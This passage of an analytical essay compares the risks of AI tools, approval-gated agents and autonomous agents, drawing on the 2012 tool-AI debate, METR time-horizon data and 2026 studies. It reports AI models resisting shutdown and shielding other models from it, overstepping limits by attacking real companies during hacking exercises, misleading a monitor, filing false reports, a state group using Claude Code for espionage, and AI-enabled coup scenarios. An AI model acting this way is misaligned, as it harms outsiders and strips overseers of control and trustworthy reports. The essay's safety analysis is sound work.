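Some philosophers regard companies as agents because a company can, for example, own property and pursue a strategy that none of its employees chose. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* applies their work to Carlsmith's account. One of these philosophers, Christian List, holds that an agent must represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and be able to act on both representations. An operator with a tool easily meets these conditions. But List and Philip Pettit also hold that a group is autonomous only to the extent that its attitudes don't reduce readily to those of its members. Although many of the pair's beliefs come from the tool, its wants reduce readily to the operator's because they all come from the operator.

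The operator and tool together are therefore better described as a person with a powerful instrument than as a new kind of agent. Carlsmith draws a similar line, counting systems made up largely of people, such as nations and corporations, as human, but warns that human systems aren't necessarily harmless. The tool alone is as passive as nuclear waste, but while the operator is free, the pair can hide, lie and fight back as an agent would.

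ZenoSr expects the objection that the operator and tool together have all of Carlsmith's properties and so confirm his account. The essay replies that the two cases still differ in how we can prevent them, how we can detect them and how many systems one person can direct. These differences are good reasons to deny that the risks are equal, provided they last as the tools improve.

ZenoSr points out that societies already have ways of stopping people, such as policing, access controls and treaties, whereas stopping a machine from developing dangerous aims is an unsolved technical problem. This contrast is smaller than it looks, because access controls also stop people from launching agents, and one way to misuse a tool is to turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. Controls work best while few people have the system, and as ZenoSr concedes, copying one costs almost nothing. As tools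 improve, fewer people are needed to do great damage, perhaps only one, so the controls have to fail less often. Deterrence should stay effective for longer, because many people who would like more power are unwilling to go to prison for it.

The difference in detection will probably fade faster. ZenoSr argues that a person directing an AI system leaves a trail of messages, purchases and decisions that investigators can learn to recognize. This is true of a tool that needs constant guidance, since a plan worked out over 500 exchanges leaves 500 records with the company that runs the tool. But a better tool might produce the whole plan in one exchange, and an operator who runs it on a private computer leaves the company no records. A good enough tool can also replace accomplices, some of whom might have exposed the plan. Somebody still has to rent the laboratory and move the money, but an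 autonomous agent would have to arrange that too.

The most durable limit is how many systems one person can direct. Someone who works eight hours a day and spends two minutes on each decision can make 240 decisions a day. If each system needs 60 decisions a day, that person can direct four systems. If each needs only one decision every ten days, they can direct 2,400. But a system that acts for ten days between decisions is an autonomous agent, so an operator working alone can't escape the limit without replacing the tool with an agent. The limit offers little protection when one decision is enough to cause the harm, as it may be for someone releasing a pathogen.

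### How far the user can be trusted

In the debate after Karnofsky's 2012 post, one commenter argued that an AI system in tool mode is no safer than the person using it. The commenter concluded that tool mode is safer than letting the same system act alone if and only if the system acting alone is less trustworthy than whoever ends up using the tool.

This rule gets some cases right that people who argue for tools usually overlook. For example, an agent with good values is safer than a pure tool when the user is a poisoner, because the agent could refuse to help. The tool has no values that would make it refuse, so it gives the poisoner an answer unless separate code blocks it.

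Another commenter objected that a person with a dangerous tool still thinks slowly, has a limited lifespan and can't improve their own mind without limit. Someone could still assassinate a dictator who had such a tool, the commenter argued, and the dictator's plan, however clever, couldn't unfold faster than its victims could notice and react. A third commenter answered that the tool would help with those weaknesses. The dictator would have excellent plans against assassins, less need for advisers who might be disloyal and perhaps better medical care.

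Part of this disagreement was about the word "tool". The commenter who proposed the rule meant a machine that takes over the world when told to, just as a can opener opens a can instead of explaining how. Such a machine is an autonomous agent that takes orders. If the machine only gives the dictator advice, people have to carry out each part of the plan, and the objection about speed is much stronger. That objection still isn't decisive, because an epidemic can spread faster than its victims can respond, no matter who started it. But even the commenter agreed that a dictator with an obedient machine would be less dangerous than an agent that could conquer the world for itself, since somebody might take the machine away.

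The "only if" in the rule is therefore too strong. A person using a tool would still have lower expected harm than an agent with equally bad intentions, because of the person's limits. Good intentions don't guarantee less harm either, because a well-meaning operator can misunderstand an answer or act on a wrong one.

The rule also covers only one user at a time, while a successful product has millions. If one person in 100,000 would use a tool for mass murder, and a million people have it, about ten of them would do so. An agent available to the same million people would get such orders from the same ten people. It might refuse some of them, but it could also have dangerous aims of its own, and every copy would share those aims.

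## The case that tools become agents and operators become a formality

A tool may be safer than an agent when it is first sold and lose that advantage later. Its developers can gradually add useful features that give it more power to act, and an operator who has read a hundred good answers may only skim the next one. In the sum for expected harm, N then rises, c falls, and G may stop being zero.

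Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2012 that a tool able to make good plans would already contain much of what makes an agent dangerous. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools and become more intelligent than them. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that the best plan a tool can find will often be to turn the tool into an agent.

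### Four parts that nobody had explained

Yudkowsky was answering Karnofsky, who had sketched a planning tool in a few lines of code during a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The program turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes, predicts the outcome of each possible action, and reports the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky objected that four parts of the program were "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they would work.

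One part of the tool has to understand what the user wants. Google Maps needs only a destination and a few settings. But someone who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease also wants to survive, and may not think to say so.

Another part has to model the world well enough to predict what an action would do, and people may be unable to understand that model. Yudkowsky gave the example of the program that won Netflix's contest for predicting film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, which made it hard to explain any given prediction. Karnofsky replied that its engineers probably had good ways to inspect it, and that software developers solve this kind of problem all the time.

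The program also has to search for plans, because it can't check every possible action. A route planner that skips some routes to save time may miss the best one, and most problems are much harder than finding a route. Researchers needed about 30 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube take 20 moves to solve, and to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A tool that improves on human plans would have to do this kind of research itself, inventing methods and running its own programs. The plan it finds will then depend partly on which plans are easy for its search to find.

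Finally, the program has to explain its plan. If a user asks a chess computer why a pawn has to move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, its users may be unable to check for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted.

### Explanations chosen for their effect

A developer might respond by having the program choose its explanations as carefully as its plans. To do so, the program would have to predict how people will react to each explanation. Yudkowsky showed the danger with an example he adapted from a reader. A patient asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The program answers that the patient will certainly die soon, and that this forecast is 99.999% reliable. This answer gets the highest score because the program predicts that the patient will despair and commit suicide,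 which would eliminate the disease at no cost.

Other scoring rules have problems too. If the program is scored on whether users end up with accurate beliefs, the grim forecast still scores well, because the patient's belief in it makes it come true. If the program is scored on good outcomes, the best-scoring answer may be a useful lie. If it is scored on the user's happiness, it may score best by persuading the user to take drugs.

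This objection does not apply to Karnofsky's sketch as written, because the sketch's last line displays the result in a fixed format and is not rewarded for the reader's reaction. The objection applies once developers reward an AI for the effects of its explanations, as they do when they train chatbots on the answers that human raters prefer. Branwen notes that raters easily fall for answers that are fluent but wrong. Bengio and colleagues later proposed a rule against rewarding a predictor for the effects of its answers, which would rule out such training.

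Yudkowsky allowed that a planning tool might turn out to be the best design. His main complaint was that making one safe would take the same expertise as making an agent safe. He also admitted that he had tried to work out exactly what is gained when a person approves a machine's suggestion, and hadn't made much progress. This leaves a large gap in the argument. A tool with all these flaws is still much safer than an agent with the same flaws if operators catch 99% of bad plans, but hardly safer if they catch 1%. The protein example is a reason to expect a low catch rate in some fields, but we can't estimate the rate from it.

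Karnofsky expected advanced AI to take the form of tools because most software seems to make suggestions to people. Yudkowsky replied that people notice mainly the software that interacts with them. A computer reallocates memory without asking its owner, and a car applies stability control without asking its driver. Programmers leave the person out whenever asking is more trouble than the answer is worth.

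### The slowest step

Branwen expects human operators to slow systems down by a larger factor as AI improves. The reason is Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Suppose a coding system needs ten minutes to write a change and its operator needs ten minutes to review it. Dropping the review would double the speed. If a better model writes the change in one minute and the review still takes ten, dropping the review would make the job 11 times as fast.

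In chess, the person's contribution has shrunk almost to nothing. At first, grandmasters playing with a program's help chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to the program but still helped it win by choosing among its suggestions. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a mouse slip. Chess suits the argument unusually well, though, because the winner is clear and a bad move loses only a game. A person who approves bank transfers may add little speed or accuracy, but gives the bank someone to hold responsible.

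That responsibility can keep an operator in place after they have stopped doing much. In the coding example, a company could cut the review from ten minutes to 30 seconds, which would shorten the whole job from 11 minutes to a minute and a half. A person would still sign off on every change. Branwen accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents. But a law can require a person's signature without ensuring that they read what they sign.

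Even Google Maps, Karnofsky's main example of a tool, may no longer fit the description. Branwen calls it a "secret agent". Google presumably tests different versions on its users and keeps those that bring in the most user traffic, and drivers who follow its directions change the road traffic that it then measures. YouTube's recommendation system used to predict the next video a person would watch. YouTube went further than Google Maps when it replaced that system with one trained by reinforcement learning, which took account of how a recommendation would affect what people watched later. The lead researcher called it YouTube's biggest launch improvement in two years. Both products only display suggestions, but software that a company selects for its effects on people can come to steer them.

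Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task. Some of these services develop new ones. A translation service, for example, stops at the end of the document, and more power would not improve the translation. Branwen summarizes the report's argument as the claim that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already objected that an economy has too many tasks, and that they change too quickly, for developers to write special software for each one.

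Some professional advice is close to Drexler's picture. According to *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic tell developers to start with the simplest solution and keep agents for open-ended tasks. The paper proposes that a team write down why it needs an agent before building one, and decide against it if a fixed procedure already works well enough, nobody can verify the outcome, or the actions are irreversible or high-stakes.

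### Learning by acting

Branwen also argues that agents will give better answers, even to questions that don't call for any action, because a system that chooses its own data can learn faster. Suppose an AI system has to find a material's melting point, which is somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. It would need roughly 1,000 tests at random temperatures to get within a degree or so, but only ten if it could choose each test to halve the remaining range.

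AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, because it could explore positions that no human game had contained. Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool. An agent can always choose to only answer, so it can match any tool if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

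The argument uses "action" very broadly. Even selecting which part of a picture to process most counts as an action, though this only makes a neural network more efficient and doesn't let it do anything in the world. A tool can do this too. Experiments are a better example of action, but people can run them on a tool's advice, as Karnofsky suggested, if they accept the delay. A system can also learn by acting in a game or simulation and then serve only as an adviser, although such training may leave it with goals.

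In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak gives a different account of where the intelligence comes from. He compares GPT models to forklifts, which have no plans of their own but let a driver carry more than a champion weightlifter can. He says 99.9% of the computation behind such a model goes into training it to predict text, and a small amount of further training turns it into a chatbot or an agent. Developers couldn't run trillions of training steps if the model had to act and wait for a result each time.

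This answers the claim that high intelligence needs agency, but not the claim that people will build agents. Barak accepts that agents are useful and that developers can turn predictors into them. A critic in the comments pointed out that this conversion is very easy and competition encourages it. The light layer may also matter more for safety than its size suggests, because if the last 0.1% of training gives a system its goals, G depends on that 0.1%.

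### A plan that uses the planner

Armstrong argues that for almost any goal, a very good plan is to let the AI system pursue it directly. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the money, energy and influence they have. The best plan will make good use of every resource, including the AI system itself, which is one of the most valuable. This argument does not depend on competition or faster learning.

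For example, a company might ask a tool for the cheapest way to answer 5,000 customer emails a day. One plan is to hire 40 people to read the emails and edit the tool's draft replies. Another is to give the tool access to the mailbox. The second is much cheaper, so a tool that ranks plans by cost will put it first even if it has no wish to be free. The "want" in the essay's title is therefore a figure of speech, at least in a case like this. Armstrong adds that the tool might be motivated to hide this part of its plan, depending on how people had programmed its preferences. But a tool with a preference about whether people accept its plan is already partly an agent.

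One reader objected that a tool told to do one finite task and stop would have no reason to create an agent that carries on. Armstrong answered that even if the tool stops as soon as it has suggested a plan, the plan can still turn it into an agent. A developer could forbid any plan that gives the system more control, which would exclude the mailbox plan but might miss subtler ones. Armstrong mentions a plan that leads people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice, which would indirectly make it an agent.

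The essay doesn't show how often real systems would recommend such plans. Armstrong called the case a toy example and said that working out how far it generalizes would be a much longer project. An operator also has to accept the plan, though many gladly would, since the mailbox plan is sensible. People could also make a tool more of an agent without the tool recommending it, and another reader asked how to prevent this when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

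### How models got the power to act

For a while, events seemed to support Karnofsky's view. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could write essays and simple programs, but it only continued text that a user gave it. It had more general ability and less agency than most people on either side of the 2012 debate had expected. But it wasn't quite the tool Karnofsky had described. Branwen had regarded the danger of planning inside a tool as mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents.

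Developers then trained such models to follow instructions and complete tasks, and connected them to other software. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, better ways of giving models memory, web browsers and control of a computer have produced increasingly powerful agents since January 2025. The reasons were largely commercial. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of Yudkowsky's later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that users want agents and investors are excited about them. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, OpenAI promises that users can delegate work to the model with more confidence.

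Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, measured the change by collecting 177,436 functions that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for agents to call. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI systems to other software. Stein sorted them into functions for perceiving (such as searching the web), reasoning (such as analyzing data) and acting (such as sending an email or moving money). Action functions rose from 27% of use to 65% over the 16 months. Much of the growth came from general-purpose functions that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer rather than perform a narrow service.

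The usage figures come from download counts, which covered 42,498 of the functions, but someone can download a function without an agent ever calling it. The counts also don't show whether a person approved each call. Stein explains that this depends on how someone has configured the agent, not on which functions it has. The study is therefore good evidence that affordances have grown, but it doesn't show whether operators have become a formality.

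It also contains something close to what Armstrong predicted. In January 2025, AI had helped write 6% of the new packages of functions. By February 2026 the share was 62%, so AI was helping to build most of the new connections through which AI acts. But people asked for this help because it saved them work, and there is no sign that a tool had recommended it.

### Longer tasks and the price of approval

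The case for removing the human operator also depends on how much an agent can finish alone. The nonprofit METR measures this by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and having AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then estimates the length of task at which an agent would succeed half the time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A two-hour time horizon means that the agent has an even chance of completing a job that would take an expert two hours, though the agent usually works several times faster than a person would.

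In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025 and then grew faster than expected. In January 2026 the longest METR had measured was about five hours, and Cotra guessed it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, though the plausible range ran from about 5 to 66. In November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that the abilities models need for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. If a 12-hour job takes 300 actions and an operator spends two minutes approving each one, the approvals take ten hours, most of the time the agent was meant to save.

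The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the method. But an error as large as the usual differences between the people METR timed would make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026) also found, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

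Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks, which mostly have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates that extend METR's chart with figures from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times longer than what models could handle at OpenAI and 41 times longer than at Google. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its own work, none met the standard it sets for employees. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Still, the newest models had gone from clearly below METR's bar on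 this task to borderline above it within a year.

People therefore still contribute most where success is a matter of judgment, and the pressure to remove them is strongest where a computer can check the result. This fits Stein's finding that software functions account for 90% of downloads. Removing the person from such work may do little harm if the automatic checks are good, because the catch rate includes the errors those checks catch. But a test that confirms a program runs correctly may not reveal that the agent deleted somebody's files while writing it.

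### Whose forecasts held up

Branwen's economic forecast has been the most accurate. Developers had working predictors that could have stayed tools, but turned them into agents because customers preferred agents. Karnofsky was right that a system can be highly capable without acting for itself, but he also thought tools should be our default picture of advanced AI, and they no longer are. He pointed out that programmers can separate calculating from acting, and this separation ended up helping developers build agents, because they could add the acting later.

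Branwen and Barak were each partly right about intelligence. Predictive training came first and produced most of the general ability, as Barak said. Reinforcement learning then brought large gains in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, much as Branwen would have expected. The 99.9% figure may not last, since *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post from early in the year, expected reinforcement learning to account for a sizable share of computing costs in 2026 or 2027.

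Yudkowsky was right that most software wouldn't ask before acting, and his worry about explanations applies to any model trained to get high ratings from people. But he was criticizing a program with a separate scoring rule, world model and search. Developers instead trained single networks that roughly do all three jobs, and they still can't fully explain how the networks do them. Drexler's idea of bounded work has held up better than his idea of narrow tools, because the same general model now answers medical questions, edits programs and fills in tax forms, usually one limited task at a time.

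Customers don't want agents that exceed their instructions, so market pressure to build agents isn't pressure to build disobedient ones. In one of OpenAI's tests, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But customers can more easily notice an agent that breaks into the wrong computer than one that has learned to hide what it does.

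It is harder to tell whether operators will become a formality. Many experienced users of Claude Code have stopped approving each step and now watch it work instead, which protects them only if they notice a mistake in time to stop it.

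## Which harms start with a person and which with the system

How much a human operator adds to safety depends on where the harm begins, because an operator watching an agent may stop its mistakes but has nobody to stop their own. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) sorts risks partly by whether they come from people, AI systems or both. Chin traces chemical, biological and nuclear attacks to people, even when a model supplies the expertise, and lists non-agentic AI as a remedy for risks that come from AI.

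Most harm is harder to sort, because a person gives an instruction and a system interprets it. The table below takes seven ways in which things can go wrong and gives the source of each under three arrangements:

| Failure | Tool with operator | Approval-gated agent | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious aim | Operator has it and acts on the tool's answers | Operator has it and approves the steps | Whoever launches the agent has it; the agent does the work |
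| Mistaken instruction | Operator; may notice when reading the answer | Operator; may notice when reading a proposal | Operator; may notice only after the damage |
| Misread output | Operator misunderstands the advice | Operator misunderstands a proposal and allows it | Agent misreads its surroundings; operator may misread its report |
| Overreach beyond the instruction | Only as advice to do too much | Agent proposes it, or does it in a step that needs no approval | Agent does it |
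| Pursuit of an unwanted goal | None, by definition | Agent, through proposals that look harmless | Agent, directly |
| Resistance to being stopped | Operator only | Operator, or an agent that works around a refusal | Operator or agent |
| Concealment | Operator only | Operator or agent | Operator or agent |

A mistaken instruction starts with a person in all three kinds of system, but the chance of catching it differs. Suppose a manager wants to take last year's leavers off the payroll and types the wrong year. A tool returns a list of 40 names, and the manager may notice that one of them still works there. An approval-gated agent asks permission for 40 removals, which gives the manager a similar chance, though they may read less carefully further down the list. An autonomous agent removes all 40, and the manager finds out when current employees aren't paid.

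A tool can overreach only in what it recommends. If asked how to make a website faster, it may also recommend switching off the security checks, but nothing happens until somebody does so. An agent that needs approval for some actions can do damage itself, in a step that nobody thought needed approval. Refusing permission stops only one action, and the agent can then propose it again in different words or reach the same end through several steps that each look harmless.

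A tool can't resist being switched off, since it does nothing between questions, but its operator can, for instance by ignoring a court order to hand it over. A tool may leave a side effect out of its answer because it failed to predict it, but only the operator has a reason to hide one. This holds only for a system that really has no goals.

### What an agent inherits from the person who launches it

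The table mostly supports the claim that an autonomous agent inherits the human failures and adds its own. Somebody has to launch the agent, and that person may have a malicious aim, give the wrong instruction or hide what the agent is for. The agent may then also overreach, pursue unwanted goals or resist being stopped.

But an agent also takes over work in which people make slips. A slip is an error by someone who knows the right action but performs another, such as miscopying a digit of an account number. Ordinary software copies the number unchanged. If a person slips once in 1,000 steps, a 500-step job has about a 39% chance of containing a slip. Avoiding slips is an advantage in long, dull and well-defined jobs, and it could outweigh the failures an agent adds if those are rare enough.

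Misreading is different because an agent has to interpret the web pages, error messages and file names that a person would otherwise interpret, and it can get them wrong. In 2026, several agents made such mistakes and harmed real companies.

### Security tests that reached real companies

AI developers test their models' hacking ability with exercises in which a model must find a secret piece of text on a target computer. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations during hacking exercises. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case and tried to explain all four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

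The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The models ran without the safeguards that ship with Anthropic's products. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours, and no person intervened between actions.

Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public Python repository. The repository removed it within the hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into the systems of unrelated organizations after the test environment shut down the machine it had been assigned to target. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the company's users' data and deleted an account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outsider's system and read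 one person's private information.

No one involved wanted to hurt these organizations. People made the first mistakes by leaving the connection open and writing prompts that set no limits on which systems the models could attack, but the models chose the targets. Anthropic blames recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm, and biased reasoning, a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the task continue. Mythos 5, for example, kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified the systems as real for only about 1% of its actions.

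In the table's terms, this was overreach and misreading rather than pursuit of an unwanted goal. Every model was still trying to finish its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. But misreading can be hard to tell from concealment. In follow-up questioning, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27% of the time when researchers described the question as a private note, and 13% when they didn't. Its reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

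The incidents are also evidence that agents make slips. The early Opus 4.6 gave its target a network address that clashed with another machine's, and so lost its connection to the target. It then tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured it. Opus 4.7 confused the real company with the fictional one in four runs. Four engineers working separately might also confuse two similar names, but one of them would be more likely to get it right because they have different habits and knowledge.

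Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents to find out what would have stopped the models. A firm note in the user's turn saying that access was prohibited stopped Opus 4.7 completely. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came just before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. When researchers offered the internal research model an official way to give up, it always took it within four turns of losing its target. A human operator could therefore have prevented much of this harm, but only by realizing that the systems were real and speaking up at the right moment. An operator who had also read that there was no internet connection might have let the first attack through.

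To see how common such behavior is, Anthropic built a simulation of the exercise and had an automated auditor run it. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the auditor tried to provoke bad behavior. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning also correctly treated something about the situation as fake. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources found no further cases as severe as the original four. This suggests that such incidents are rare, but it doesn't show how often they happen with customers' agents, which do different work.

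A model can take unauthorized actions even without a faulty connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. The model took a series of unauthorized actions there too.

### Models that carry on after a request to stop

An operator who notices an agent going wrong still has to be able to stop it. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave 13 models a list of math problems. Partway through, a message warned the models that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted and answered later problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to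 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

Some of the resistance to shutdown was probably confusion, because the user had told the models to solve the problems and hadn't initially said which instruction took priority. A team at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to shut down. Telling the models why they were being shut down also worked, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

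Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, removed another source of confusion by letting models check who had sent a request to stop. They inserted the request into recordings of agents partway through software tasks, and the model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check of the sender's digital signature. They tested seven models on 150 tasks and recorded sessions, with six wordings of the request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials.

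The models failed to stop in 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of trials on the three sets of tasks. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. Some models carried on even after the check confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 postponed one shutdown because its repair was finished but not yet submitted.

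On the two benchmark sets, most of the models that failed to stop proposed the next command without objecting. The test software blocked those commands, so the models were in effect working behind an approval step that refused everything. An autonomous agent would have run the commands. This is a point in favor of approval-gated agents, since a person can withhold approval without the agent's cooperation.

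An agent that obeyed every stop request would also be dangerous, because anyone could sabotage it. Without the signature check, Fable 5 failed to stop in 23% of command-line trials, up from 0%. But when Biyani and colleagues planted false stop requests in the data that the agents were reading, Fable 5 stopped for only one of 32. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had usually obeyed the genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the false ones. An operator therefore needs a reliable way to prove who is asking.

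These trials would miss an agent that persuades its operator never to send the request. They also cover only models pursuing a task that a user gave them, not models pursuing goals they picked up in training. They are therefore better evidence about overreach than about G, the harm from misalignment.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) studied what leads models to break rules. They gave ten models seven simulated office jobs, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one job, a cost-control program was about to end the training of a machine-learning model. The agent could save its work and request an extension, or tamper with the shutdown controls. Every model did every job three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs.

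The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these. The figure slightly overstates rule-breaking, because two of the eight conditions allowed the shortcut. Blocking the approved procedure raised the count from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210, but telling a model that success was critical made no difference.

The same pattern appears in three of the four security incidents, where models attacked outsiders after losing their target or failing for a long time to get what they wanted from it. A practical remedy is to give an agent an acceptable way to fail. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, an official way to report the obstacle reduced the use of shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4, as did two kinds of policy reminder. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that any model was planning against its users, but some final reports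 were false. One said the finance department had approved a transfer of credits that was in fact unauthorized.

Models have also protected each other. In a study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, all seven models tested acted to keep another model from being shut down (Fortune, 2026). The researchers described behavior that included deception and disabling shutdown controls. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that studies of this kind often put models under specially designed pressure, so this one is better evidence of what models can do than of how often they would do it.

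Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations, but doesn't think we can infer that they would resist when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. The models that resisted shutdown while solving math problems weren't about to hurt anyone. The usual theoretical argument is that surviving helps with almost any goal. But an agent may have several goals, and an agent that also cares about human welfare would have a reason to let people stop it, as would an agent with most other goals, since a catastrophe would set those back too.

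This is a fair limit on what the experiments support. But they did find some resistance in agents at low stakes, and a pure tool has none at any stakes, so the limit doesn't make an agent as safe as a tool. How much this difference matters at high stakes depends on future agents' goals, which none of these tests measured.

### Attacks that people direct

The evidence so far of harm that starts with a person comes mainly from criminals and spies using agents. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-backed group. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had Claude Code carry out 80% to 90%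 of the intrusion work.

Anthropic estimated that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Even if each of the 30 targets had needed six decisions, one person spending two minutes per decision could have made all 180 in six hours. One person could therefore already direct many systems.

The harm nevertheless started with people, who wanted the information and chose the victims. The agent had no reason of its own to attack anyone. An operator was present throughout, but this did not make anyone safer. The harm counts as misuse, which is the term O in the sum for expected harm.

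But the case doesn't show that a tool would have been as dangerous. With a system that only gave advice, the group would have had to do most of that 80% to 90% by hand, so it would have needed more people or attacked fewer organizations. Unlike a state, a lone criminal usually can't afford more people, so the difference between a tool and an agent probably matters more for small groups than for governments.

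Spying is only one form of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Comparing the number of these cases with the four security incidents wouldn't show that people cause most of the harm. The report can include only misuse that Anthropic detected on its own models, and the company found the incidents by searching different records for something else. Many more people also use these systems every day than run hacking tests with the safeguards off.

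### Seizing power without other people

Until now, the largest harms have usually needed many people, and any of them could refuse. The plotters who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 included the defense minister and the head of the KGB. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In their 2025 work on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued that sufficiently capable AI would remove this check. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. The leaders of an AI company could build secretly loyal systems that would pass inspection and act on that loyalty only after an army depended on them. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use its skill at strategy, persuasion and hacking to gain power until nobody could oppose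 them. The check disappears in the same way if the AI acts for itself, because people have no chance to refuse when a plan doesn't need their help.

Replacing people with AI could make a coup easier. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people to obey, and each has a 99% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is about 1 in 23,000. If 1,000 copies of one AI model fill the same posts, they will probably all make the same decision, so the chance could be close to 99%. This calculation overstates the protection that people provide, since soldiers influence one another's decisions and a coup can survive a few refusals. But a plotter would still find it harder to persuade many separate people than to control a single model.

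By this argument, an obedient agent seems nearly as dangerous as a disobedient one, at least in the worst harm it could do. The argument applies much less to a tool, because its user still has to recruit people to guard television stations and arrest judges, though good advice from the tool might help the user persuade them.

This danger lies in the future, because today's armies and ministries consist mostly of people and AI can't yet do most of their work. But governments may replace staff to save money or keep up with rivals, and the protection those people provided could disappear without anyone deciding to give it up.

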